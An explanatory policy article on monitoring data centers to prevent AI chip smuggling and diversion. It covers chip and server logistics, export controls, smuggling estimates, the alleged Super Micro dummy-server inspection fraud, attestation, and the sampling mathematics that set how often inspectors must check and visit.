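# Continuous monitoring of data centers to prevent AI chip smuggling and diversion

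## AI chips, declared data centers and how chips go missing

Continuous monitoring of data centers means watching a site without interruption, using equipment, resident inspectors or both, to confirm that its AI chips stay there. An AI chip is a high-performance processor built for training or running large AI models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of these chips, so governments care where they are. The United States restricts their sale to China, and some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development partly by keeping count of chips. Both policies fail if someone can secretly move a chip from the building where it was reported to another. *Diversion* means moving a chip away from its declared or authorized place, user or purpose, and smuggling it across a border is the best-known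 form.

The ordinary safeguard is a routine inspection, in which an inspector visits the site and checks a sample of the chips against its records. Whether it makes sense to monitor the site between visits as well depends partly on how hard it is to carry the chips out.

### Chips, servers and racks

An AI chip can't work on its own, so manufacturers mount several in a *server*, a metal-cased computer with its own memory and network connections. Data centers stack servers in *racks*, tall steel frames that stand in rows. Nvidia's own H100 server, the DGX H100, holds eight chips. It is 36 centimeters high, 48 wide and 90 deep, and weighs up to 130 kilograms, or 170 in its shipping box, according to the data sheet from Nvidia (2023). Nvidia lists a later eight-chip model, the DGX B200, at 142 kilograms. Two people with a lift and a van could move one of these servers. A thousand H100s fill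 125 servers, which weigh about 21 tonnes in their shipping boxes, or one heavily loaded truck.

The value of a truckload of chips depends on its destination. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study from a research group that tracks AI computing, values one alleged consignment of about 5,600 H100s at $140 million in manufacturers' prices, or $25,000 a chip and $200,000 for a server of eight. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s for a customer in China, or $50,000 a chip. By these figures, a server roughly doubles in value on the way to China, and a truckload of a thousand chips gains about $25 million.

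Newer hardware packs the chips more densely. Nvidia's product documentation page *Hardware* describes a rack that works as a single machine, with 72 Blackwell-generation chips in 18 flat drawers, or *trays*, of four chips each. The rack weighs 1.36 metric tons, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. Epoch AI's figures for two large batches in which at least half the chips were Blackwells work out to $31,000 to $34,000 a chip. At that price, the chips in a full rack would cost between $2.2 million and $2.5 million.

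In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion and cited the weight of a Grace Blackwell system, "nearly two tonnes", as a reason not to worry (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). TechRadar gives a much lower weight, but the exact figure hardly matters because the rack can be taken apart. Lenovo, which sells a version with the next generation of chips, lists one tray at 29 kilograms, about the weight of an overpacked suitcase. The tray is 44 centimeters wide, 77 deep and less than 5 thick, and it holds four chips worth well over $100,000. Lenovo designs the parts for easy replacement and recommends that customers who want next-day repairs keep spare trays on site, equal to 2% of their order. A large data center may therefore have unplugged working trays in storage.

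A stolen tray is of little use to a buyer without a matching rack, because it draws power from a bar running down the rack and needs a supply of cooling water. The older eight-chip server is better suited to smuggling because it has its own power supplies and runs almost anywhere with enough electricity and cold air.

### Two reasons to keep track of chips

Export controls are meant to keep chips with users the seller's government has approved. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for these controls. The department imposed controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to Epoch AI, in April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules, then lifted that restriction in July. The basic problem has stayed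 the same as the rules have changed. A chip may lawfully go to a data center in Malaysia, for example, and the American government would like to know that it is still there a year later.

Suppose two rival governments agree to cap the size of AI training runs, or to pause them. Each would list its data centers (the *declared facilities*) and the chips in them, and each would want assurance that the other had not moved chips to a hidden site to evade the limits. A body called the *verifier* would have to check this. The closest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons. An agreement of this kind for AI chips is still only a proposal.

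Export controls and an agreement call for much of the same equipment, but export controls mainly restrict where chips end up. A smuggled chip has to cross a border, which can leave a trail of customs entries, freight bills and invoices. Under an agreement, a violation could consist of moving a chip twenty kilometers within the same country, with no paperwork at all.

A verifier also has less leverage over a major power than BIS has over a company. BIS can fine a company or cut off its supply of new chips, and a foreign cloud company that depends on American hardware has a reason to cooperate. A major power that already owns many chips, and perhaps makes its own, has less to fear from being cut off. It also controls the roads, police and airport around the site.

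### From the factory to the scrap heap

Nvidia designs its chips and contract manufacturers make them, but most buyers never deal with either. Huang described how the chips reach data centers in Senate testimony on December 3, 2026. According to ANI's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026), Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' parts and supply the finished systems to data centers and cloud providers. Distributors and resellers often act as intermediaries. By the time a chip is running, it may have had four or five owners in as many countries, and it could have gone missing at each handover.

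The reseller stage suits small operators. According to CNAS, shell companies in third countries buy modest quantities of chips and re-export them, and resellers in China report tactics as simple as relabeling the shipments as tea or toys. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga to the Commerce Secretary (Office of Senator Cotton, 2026) lists several such cases, including a ring that bought through straw purchasers and removed the manufacturer's labels. The chips in these cases go missing before they reach any data center.

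Smugglers need a more convincing customer to obtain larger quantities, and the other main route CNAS describes uses real cloud companies that they set up as fronts. The company rents space, buys chips in bulk directly from server makers or the chip maker, and sends some of them onward. This is harder to spot because the business exists and a visitor will find chips there, so detecting the diversion requires checking whether all of the chips are present.

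Once a chip is installed in a rack, it will probably stay in use for years, but there are many legitimate reasons to move it during that time. Technicians swap failed trays for spares and return broken units to the manufacturer under warranty. Operators shift equipment between halls or sell it when a newer generation arrives. Any of these moves can serve as cover for diversion. A tray recorded as faulty might work perfectly well, and a pallet sent to the recycler might contain usable chips. Diversion is hardest to notice at disposal, because nobody expects to see the chip again. To guard against it, a verifier has to witness the chip's destruction or track it to its next owner.

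### Thieves, insiders and hosts

When an outside thief or a dishonest employee takes chips, the operator is the victim and has every reason to stop them. The outsider breaks in or hijacks a truck, while the employee has a badge and knows which spares nobody has counted lately. *Security* means protecting against such theft with measures that banks and jewelers also use, namely fences, guards, cameras, background checks, and rules that no single person may both remove a part and sign for it. If security fails, the operator loses valuable property and will most likely report it.

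These security measures don't help when the operator itself wants to remove the chips. The guards work for the operator and will let the chips out, the cameras record to the operator's disks, the operator can enter anything into the stock database, and the truck at the loading dock has a valid pass. The state where the site is located can also defeat these measures by giving the operator orders or sending soldiers. The operator and the state together are the *host*. Detecting diversion by the host requires *monitoring*, in the narrow sense of observation by someone independent of the host, with records that the host cannot alter. The same camera over a loading dock can serve for security or monitoring, depending on who holds the recording and who receives the alarm.

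People often blur this distinction. According to Caro, Huang said in spring 2025 that Nvidia's buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". Many no doubt do, since a company that has spent $200,000 on a server wants to keep it, and self-monitoring is a sensible protection against burglars. But an operator wants to keep a server only as long as it is worth more in the data center than it would fetch in Shenzhen. When the gray market pays twice the purchase price, a front company has a reason to sell.

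The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, has brought this problem to public attention. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia until Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang attributed the decision to Nvidia's own visits to Megaspeed's sites, where the company seemed reluctant to let the visitors see some of the boxes. The episode shows how visitors depend on the host's goodwill, and Nvidia, as the supplier, also had a very large account at stake. It doesn't prove where any chip went, and Huang told the senators that he had no evidence of illegal smuggling by the company, according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026).

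Independent monitoring also helps a verifier check the host's explanation for missing chips, even when the cause is ordinary theft. Suppose a yearly count comes up 400 chips short, and the host blames thieves or a clerk's mistake. Either could be true, but a verifier with only the two yearly counts cannot tell whether the host was robbed or diverted the chips itself. A dated record of what left through which door would at least give the verifier something to check the explanation against. Under an agreement between rivals, where an unexplained shortage could end the agreement, an honest host might want that record as much as the verifier does.

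### How many chips go missing

Few still seriously dispute that AI chips are smuggled. Mollman reports that Huang told the December hearing he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", though he maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) begins with the chairman, Tim Scott, listing smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access to chips abroad as ways around the controls. The Cotton letter quotes an earlier remark by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that the agency catches significant smuggling but worries that this is "just the tip of the iceberg".

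How big the iceberg is, nobody knows. The totals in circulation all come from models, and their ranges are enormous.

CNAS made the best-known early estimate of how many chips were smuggled, for 2024. Its analysts ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times to see the spread of results. The quantities described the two routes above, and included how many front companies exist, how much each one orders and what share it passes on. The median was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough cross-check, the analysts searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may overstate what they have.

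Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first takes known allegations from indictments and press investigations, discounts them for exaggeration, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (about 200 to 12,000). Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI reports its main results in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would give the same computing capacity. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Combining them gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the combined median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total AI computing power.

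Epoch AI also sets out its results in plain chips, next to those of CNAS and of an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk who extended the CNAS model into 2025:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

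The three estimates are hardly independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the market half of its model from CNAS. The other half of Epoch AI's model depends most on the share of smuggling that is ever detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it treats 10% as possible too. Halving that share would double the total scaled up from detected cases.

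C4ADS (2026), a research organization that works from public records, counted only the cases it could document. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, those shipments held perhaps several hundred chips, a tiny fraction of the modeled totals. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The gap gives some idea of how little smuggling shows up in public records and how much of the larger totals is inference.

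### How much of it came out of a data center

For monitoring data centers, the total number of missing chips matters less than the share that were in a declared site when they went missing. No published figure exists for that share, but Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, which adds up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents, allows a rough estimate.

Half of that computing power comes from one case, in which American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, the front company had no capacity to store or use the servers it ordered, so most of them can never have run at the location listed in the paperwork. Smaller cases make up roughly another tenth, and Epoch AI notes that all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. On this evidence, roughly 60% of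 the known total probably left the legal supply chain before anyone installed it.

Megaspeed accounts for the remaining 40%, but it is unclear whether any of its chips were diverted. The company imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia's inspectors found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may never have reached those sites, or may have arrived and been moved elsewhere. They may also be in a warehouse for an innocent reason, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted. If the missing chips were all in current eight-chip servers, the servers would weigh nearly 900 tonnes, which would be hard to move unnoticed.

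Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (November 2026) describes an ongoing Malaysian inquiry into whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, and new charges in Singapore over the purchase of 917 servers. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. The server maker Gigabyte then said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). A continuous monitoring record would show whether that server ever ran in a Malaysian data center.

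Epoch AI's list contains no clear example of chips that an inspector counted in a rack and that later disappeared from it. This is some reason not to spend much on monitoring data centers, at least for export controls, because most of the known diversion happens earlier in the supply chain, and better checks on distributors and buyers would catch more of it. But the record favors kinds of diversion that leave evidence. Reporters and prosecutors rely on invoices, customs data and brokers who talk, and a server tray that is sent out as "faulty" and never returned produces little of that. Smugglers also choose the easiest method, and they have little reason to remove installed servers while a shell company can order new ones. That could change if governments made ordering harder.

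The upstream record is a poor guide for an international agreement, because most of the chips that matter would already be installed when the agreement took effect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that total is 220,000, a third of the estimated number smuggled.

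## How chip inspections work today and how they have been deceived

A routine inspection of a data center is mostly stocktaking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends a procedure for these inspections. Avellar and Grunewald wrote it for American export controls, but they expect the same methods to help with international agreements on AI. The procedure has to withstand determined cheating. American prosecutors allege, for example, that one smuggling ring prepared for inspections with a hair dryer, stickers and thousands of fake servers.

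### An inspection, step by step

Before the visit, the company sends BIS or a private auditor the export license, a statement of what the chips are for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and logs of what has arrived and left. It also gives the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit auditors for this work because the agency is too small to do it all, but no accreditation system exists yet.

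On site, the inspectors count the chips and compare the total with what the company reported to BIS. Reading every serial number in a hall of 10,000 chips is impractical, so they draw a random sample, check those numbers against the list and look at the operator's equipment database. They need to draw the sample on the spot, because a host that learns the night before which chips they will check needs to have only those chips in place.

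The inspectors then photograph what they have checked, with the time and coordinates attached to each picture, and save copies of the matching inventory records. Photographs are weak evidence against a careful cheat, since a good replica also looks real in a picture. But they let someone else examine the labels months later if suspicions arise. In the final report, the inspectors list the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the company's explanations, and recommend whether BIS should investigate further.

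Avellar and Grunewald allow for both scheduled and unannounced visits, depending on the risk. Surprise visits are harder abroad. An American official can't simply walk into a data center in Malaysia, so the operator will probably have some warning.

A cheaper alternative is a video walkthrough, in which an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor tells them what to do, such as which rack to open or what code to hold up to the lens. Unpredictable instructions make it hard to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. They don't help the auditor detect a fake server, which is probably easier to pass off as real on video than in person. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of video walkthroughs as medium and of on-site inspections as high, but the high rating depends on the inspectors doing more than reading labels.

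### The list of what should be there

An inspector can't tell that chips are missing without knowing which chips should be there, and BIS often doesn't know. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency's records come from license applications and export filings, which cover everything ever shipped to a customer but not what the customer has since returned, scrapped or sold. The general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs.

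Suppose a data center has received 2,000 chips over three years. It has returned 40 under warranty and lawfully sold 300, so 1,660 should remain. An inspector counts 1,600. The export filings still list all 2,000, so 400 appear to be missing, and the operator can produce valid paperwork for 340 of them. The 60 that were diverted are easy to miss among so many legitimate returns and sales. An inspector with an up-to-date list would have expected 1,660 chips and seen immediately that 60 were unaccounted for.

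An operator that writes its own chip inventory can leave out the chips it has sold, and every serial number the inspector samples from the list will still match. Inspectors should therefore compare the list with the shipping records of the chip manufacturer and the server maker, which the operator can't edit.

Even rough knowledge of how many chips a site should hold can help an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who knows only that the number should be very large will notice if the building is too small for them. This helps detect crude diversion of whole shipments, but not the loss of a few dozen trays.

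### What BIS checks now

BIS calls its visits *end-use checks*. It makes some before granting a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine. It makes others, known as post-shipment verifications, after delivery, to confirm that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. BIS stations export control officers at some American embassies and consulates to do this work. These officers are responsible for every kind of controlled product, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so they can spend only part of their time on AI chips. It is hard to establish from public sources how many checks a year involve AI chips or how many officers are available to make them.

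The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which has to pay for licensing and investigations as well as inspections abroad. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would leave the agency with too few resources for its duties, and they describe its technology as outdated. They conclude that BIS should keep on-site inspections for high-risk exports and leave much of the routine checking to private companies.

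BIS asks more of operators in its Data Center Validated End User program. Under the program, which BIS created in 2024, an approved data center can receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operator must keep inventory logs, report to BIS twice a year, satisfy the agency about its physical security, and accept on-site reviews by American officials. Avellar and Grunewald still described the logs and reports as current requirements in September 2026, and they suggest that BIS could require other buyers to keep inventory records too.

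That would solve much of the problem of the missing list. But the operator writes the logs and reports only every six months. A chip that leaves in January might not be missing from any report until July, and then only if the operator is honest. The value of the logs depends on the on-site review, and so on whether the reviewers can tell a real server from a fake.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, the California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account is based on prosecutors' allegations, and only Sun has been convicted.

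The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the route. The front company, called Company-1 in the indictment, was based in Southeast Asia and ordered servers as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a firm figure for the diversion only between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers went to China.

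That is more than the administration has requested to run BIS for a year. At $200,000 to $270,000 each, it is roughly 2,000 to 2,500 servers, or sixteen to twenty truckloads, in about three weeks.

Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped to control what the auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data center space. At the same prices, $2.5 billion buys around 10,000 servers, which would need about 100 megawatts of electricity at roughly ten kilowatts each. Few buildings can supply that much, so an auditor could have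 tested the leases by asking to see the power connection.

For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking replicas of the real ones. The real servers had already gone to China. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that, according to prosecutors, a company auditor who should have been at a separate inspection was enjoying himself elsewhere at the front company's expense.

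In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, and the defendants allegedly brought out some of the same dummies. Beforehand, Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers, moved the stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Sun also made false statements to the officer during the visit, according to AsiaOne's account of the indictment in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm, which is why they want inspectors to have everyone's credentials in advance.

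The Commerce officer may not have been fooled. The Justice Department describes the staging as "an attempt to pass" the inspection, and prosecutors brought charges about three months later. But the inspection came seven months after the big shipments of the previous spring, too late to stop them even if the officer recognized the dummies immediately.

Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded Sun and the broker working on the labels, and the Justice Department has published stills. The footage showed the deception, but an inspector who didn't have it during the inspection couldn't use it.

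### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea establishes his guilt and supports the general account, but it doesn't prove the charges against anyone else.

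Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

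On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links the scheme to Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer in Singapore. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors quoted in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) said some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.

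The new charges describe another way around a compliance hold. Super Micro had blocked sales to Megaspeed in about February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives these details and notes that Megaspeed has called its business lawful. A hold on a customer's name stops only orders placed under that name, so a physical check has to catch servers ordered under other names.

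### What a replica can't imitate

*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, blames the industry's practice of checking itself. That is a fair criticism of the August audit, since the seller's own managers allegedly helped to defeat it. But the December inspector worked for the government, and the defendants allegedly expected the same props to work, so using independent inspectors is of limited help if props can pass the inspection.

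More frequent visits would not have solved the problem either. If a replica passes a label check every time, weekly checks detect no more than yearly ones. Frequent visits would have forced the smugglers to leave the dummies in place and keep paying rent, and each visit would have been another chance for someone to make a mistake. But the smugglers allegedly planned to use the same dummies at least twice, which suggests that they weren't very worried about repeated inspections.

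Inspectors can do better by choosing a test that the host can't pass without the chip. The possible checks differ greatly in what they demand of a cheat:

| What the inspector does | What the host needs in order to pass without the real chips |
|---|---|
| Counts boxes or servers | Empty casings |
| Reads serial numbers | Casings with the original labels |
| Opens a server and looks inside | Convincing dummy parts |
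| Switches it on | Any cheap working computer in the right casing |
| Runs a demanding timed calculation, with the network unplugged | Other chips of similar power |
| Asks for attestation, with the network unplugged | A copy of the sampled chip's secret key |

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check the labels for signs of tampering. Both checks would have made the alleged deception harder. For stronger assurance, they suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming with *attestation*, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity cryptographically.

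Attestation works because each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, and the manufacturer can vouch for the matching public key. The inspector generates a random number and sends it to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is new each time, the host can't replay an old signature. One genuine chip can't produce signatures for other chips because each has a different key.

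The inspector has to unplug the network because a fake server could otherwise forward the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen and return its answer. Disconnecting the cables and attaching the inspector's own laptop makes this much harder. A hidden radio link could still relay the number, though the extra delay might reveal it. Chips can also use response delays to show roughly where they are.

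Checking a server that is already running in a rack requires only a short interruption, but a boxed one needs unpacking and a suitable power supply, and the newest racks also need cooling water. Smugglers may favor warehouses partly because the host has a plausible excuse for not switching on a boxed server. An inspector could decline to count any sampled server that the host can't start. It is also reasonable to ask why a company would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of rapidly depreciating hardware in boxes.

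In the alleged Super Micro scheme, one such test might have been enough, because the real servers were gone and nearly any box chosen at random would have failed. A host that keeps 95% of its chips and replaces the rest with dummies is harder to catch, and an inspector must use statistics to work out how many chips to test.

Attestation has a further weakness under an agreement between rival governments, because the verifier has to trust whoever made the keys. A state could order a chip maker under its control to keep copies of the secret keys, and a dummy loaded with the right copy would then pass. China and the United States each have this reason to doubt keys made by the other's companies. The timed calculation would be more useful here, because it tests for computing power and doesn't depend on keys. It would not identify a particular chip, but a country that has to keep equally powerful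 chips in the racks gains little by moving the originals.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine them and send them back. They argue that the burden would be small because data centers routinely swap out chips. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

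The idea is appealing because fraud would be much harder at an embassy test bench than in the host's own warehouse. BIS would first need a central registry of chips, and the embassies would need storage and trained staff. The 48-hour deadline may also be too long, since that is enough time to fly a single chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur in hand luggage and give it to a courier there. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established shipping company, which would establish where the parcel was sent from but not where the chip was the day before. The method is probably better against large diversions than small ones, because someone who had smuggled out thousands of chips would find repeated requests a nuisance and might eventually make a mistake.

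### Tighter checks in 2026

In July 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reported that the investigations had led Nvidia to make its checks on AI servers stricter. Nvidia is also developing software that uses communication delays to estimate a chip's location, according to Avellar and Grunewald. This would spare inspectors some visits, but only for installed and connected chips. The software could not distinguish a real server boxed in a warehouse from a dummy.

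Super Micro's response has been mainly internal. It dismissed Sun, cut ties with the other two men and appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its independent directors, helped by a law firm and a consultancy, opened an investigation that also covers the company's wider trade compliance program. The company has strong reasons beyond the law to be thorough. Its shares fell 33% in a day after the charges, and it had been in trouble over export controls before, according to Fortune (2026).

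Whether these changes would stop a similar scheme depends on details such as who can lift a hold on shipments. Super Micro already had compliance staff in 2025, and prosecutors say they grew suspicious of the right customer and stopped its shipments. Senior sales staff then allegedly got the shipments moving again. A server maker could prevent that by barring sales staff from lifting holds or choosing auditors, and by releasing the next large order only after a sample of the last one has been switched on and attested at the customer's site.

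## When inspections are too infrequent to catch moved chips

Even a flawless inspection shows only which chips are at a site on the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024) address this gap in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have proposed an international halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. In their basic scheme, countries declare their data centers, keep a register of the chips and admit inspectors who check a random sample, with cameras and perimeter controls as a fallback. Declared sites may also need continuous monitoring if routine visits would be too infrequent to catch chips "being moved and used". They think this is technically possible today but politically difficult, because foreign inspectors or their equipment would have to stay in the building.

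Their argument is conditional, and they don't work out when the condition holds. That depends on how many chips inspectors check and how often they visit, compared with how quickly missing chips can do harm.

### How many chips to check

If a host has removed 100 of the 10,000 chips at a site, an inspector who picks one serial number at random has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is still there. The chance of picking n such chips in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector must bring that figure down to 10%, which takes 230 picks.

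Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the general formula:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

N is the number of chips that should be at the site, M is the number missing, p is the desired chance of finding at least one gap, and ln is the natural logarithm. Baker multiplies the result by the number of inspections a year to get the annual workload. The 2001 edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* from the IAEA gives two values of p that the agency used in its own sampling plans, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low", and they lead to very different workloads:

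| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 5 |
| 1% | 230 | 23 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 220 |

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. This helps inspectors at a large data center, but a host that controls many data centers can also benefit by spreading the removals across them. If the host takes 1,000 chips from one site of 10,000, an inspector needs only 22 checks for a 90% chance of noticing. If it takes the same 1,000 in small lots from a national stock of a million, inspectors need about 2,300 checks across the country for the same chance.

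The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because it assumes the inspector might pick the same chip twice. The error matters only when the sample is a large part of the stock. If one chip is missing from a site with 1,000, the formula gives 2,300 checks, but an inspector who never repeats a chip needs only 900.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every check is reliable. If the host has put replicas in the empty slots and the inspector recognizes only half of them, detecting that 1% of the chips are missing takes 460 checks instead of 230.

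Someone also has to choose M. The IAEA's equivalent is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. There is no agreed figure for AI chips, but a government could work one out by starting from the computation it wants to prevent.

### Catching a training run instead of a missing chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) takes this approach. It proposes building software into each chip that would save a fingerprint of the model the chip is training at random moments, on average once every ten days. If an inspector later found a fingerprint from a banned training run on even one chip, the operator would have to account for the whole run.

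The inspector doesn't know how many chips took part but can calculate the minimum. Let H be the number of operations in the run, a the number that one chip performs in a day, and T the length of the run in days. The run then needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing that by C, the operator's total number of chips, gives the share that took part, which replaces M/N in Baker's formula:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

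Here s is the number of chips to check in each monitoring period of Tm days, and f is the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. The expression containing e is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint during the period, which is 95% for a 30-day period. The final factor, Tm/T, reduces the sample because a long run spans several rounds of inspection.

Shavit calculates that inspectors would need 24,300 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at an operator with 100,000 H100s. For the same chance of catching a run about 30 times larger, they would need 771 checks, and for one about 400 times larger, only 60. Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips or keep them busy for longer.

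Shavit also finds that using fewer chips for a longer time would hardly help an operator escape detection. Each check is less likely to hit a participating chip, but the inspectors get more rounds of checks, so the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

These results depend on the fingerprints, which stay on the chip after the run. An inspector who arrives three weeks after the run can still find them, unless the host has tampered with the chip. An ordinary inspection has no such log, so a chip that was away for three weeks and then returned looks the same as one that never moved. The inspector can catch the move only by arriving while the chip is gone.

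### How often to visit

If inspectors come on fixed dates, a host can send chips away the morning after one visit and bring them back the evening before the next, with no risk at all. Visits at random times remove that certainty. If inspectors make r visits a year on average, and the chips are away for d years, the chance of at least one visit during the absence is:

1 − e^(−rd)

This is a standard formula for random events, but applying it to absent chips is an original calculation, as are the figures below that build on it. The calculation assumes that the host cannot predict the visits and that any visit while the chips are gone reveals their absence.

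| Chips away for | 1 random visit a year | 12 a year | 52 a year | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 22% | 95% | over 99% | 9 |
| 30 days | 8% | 63% | 99% | 28 |
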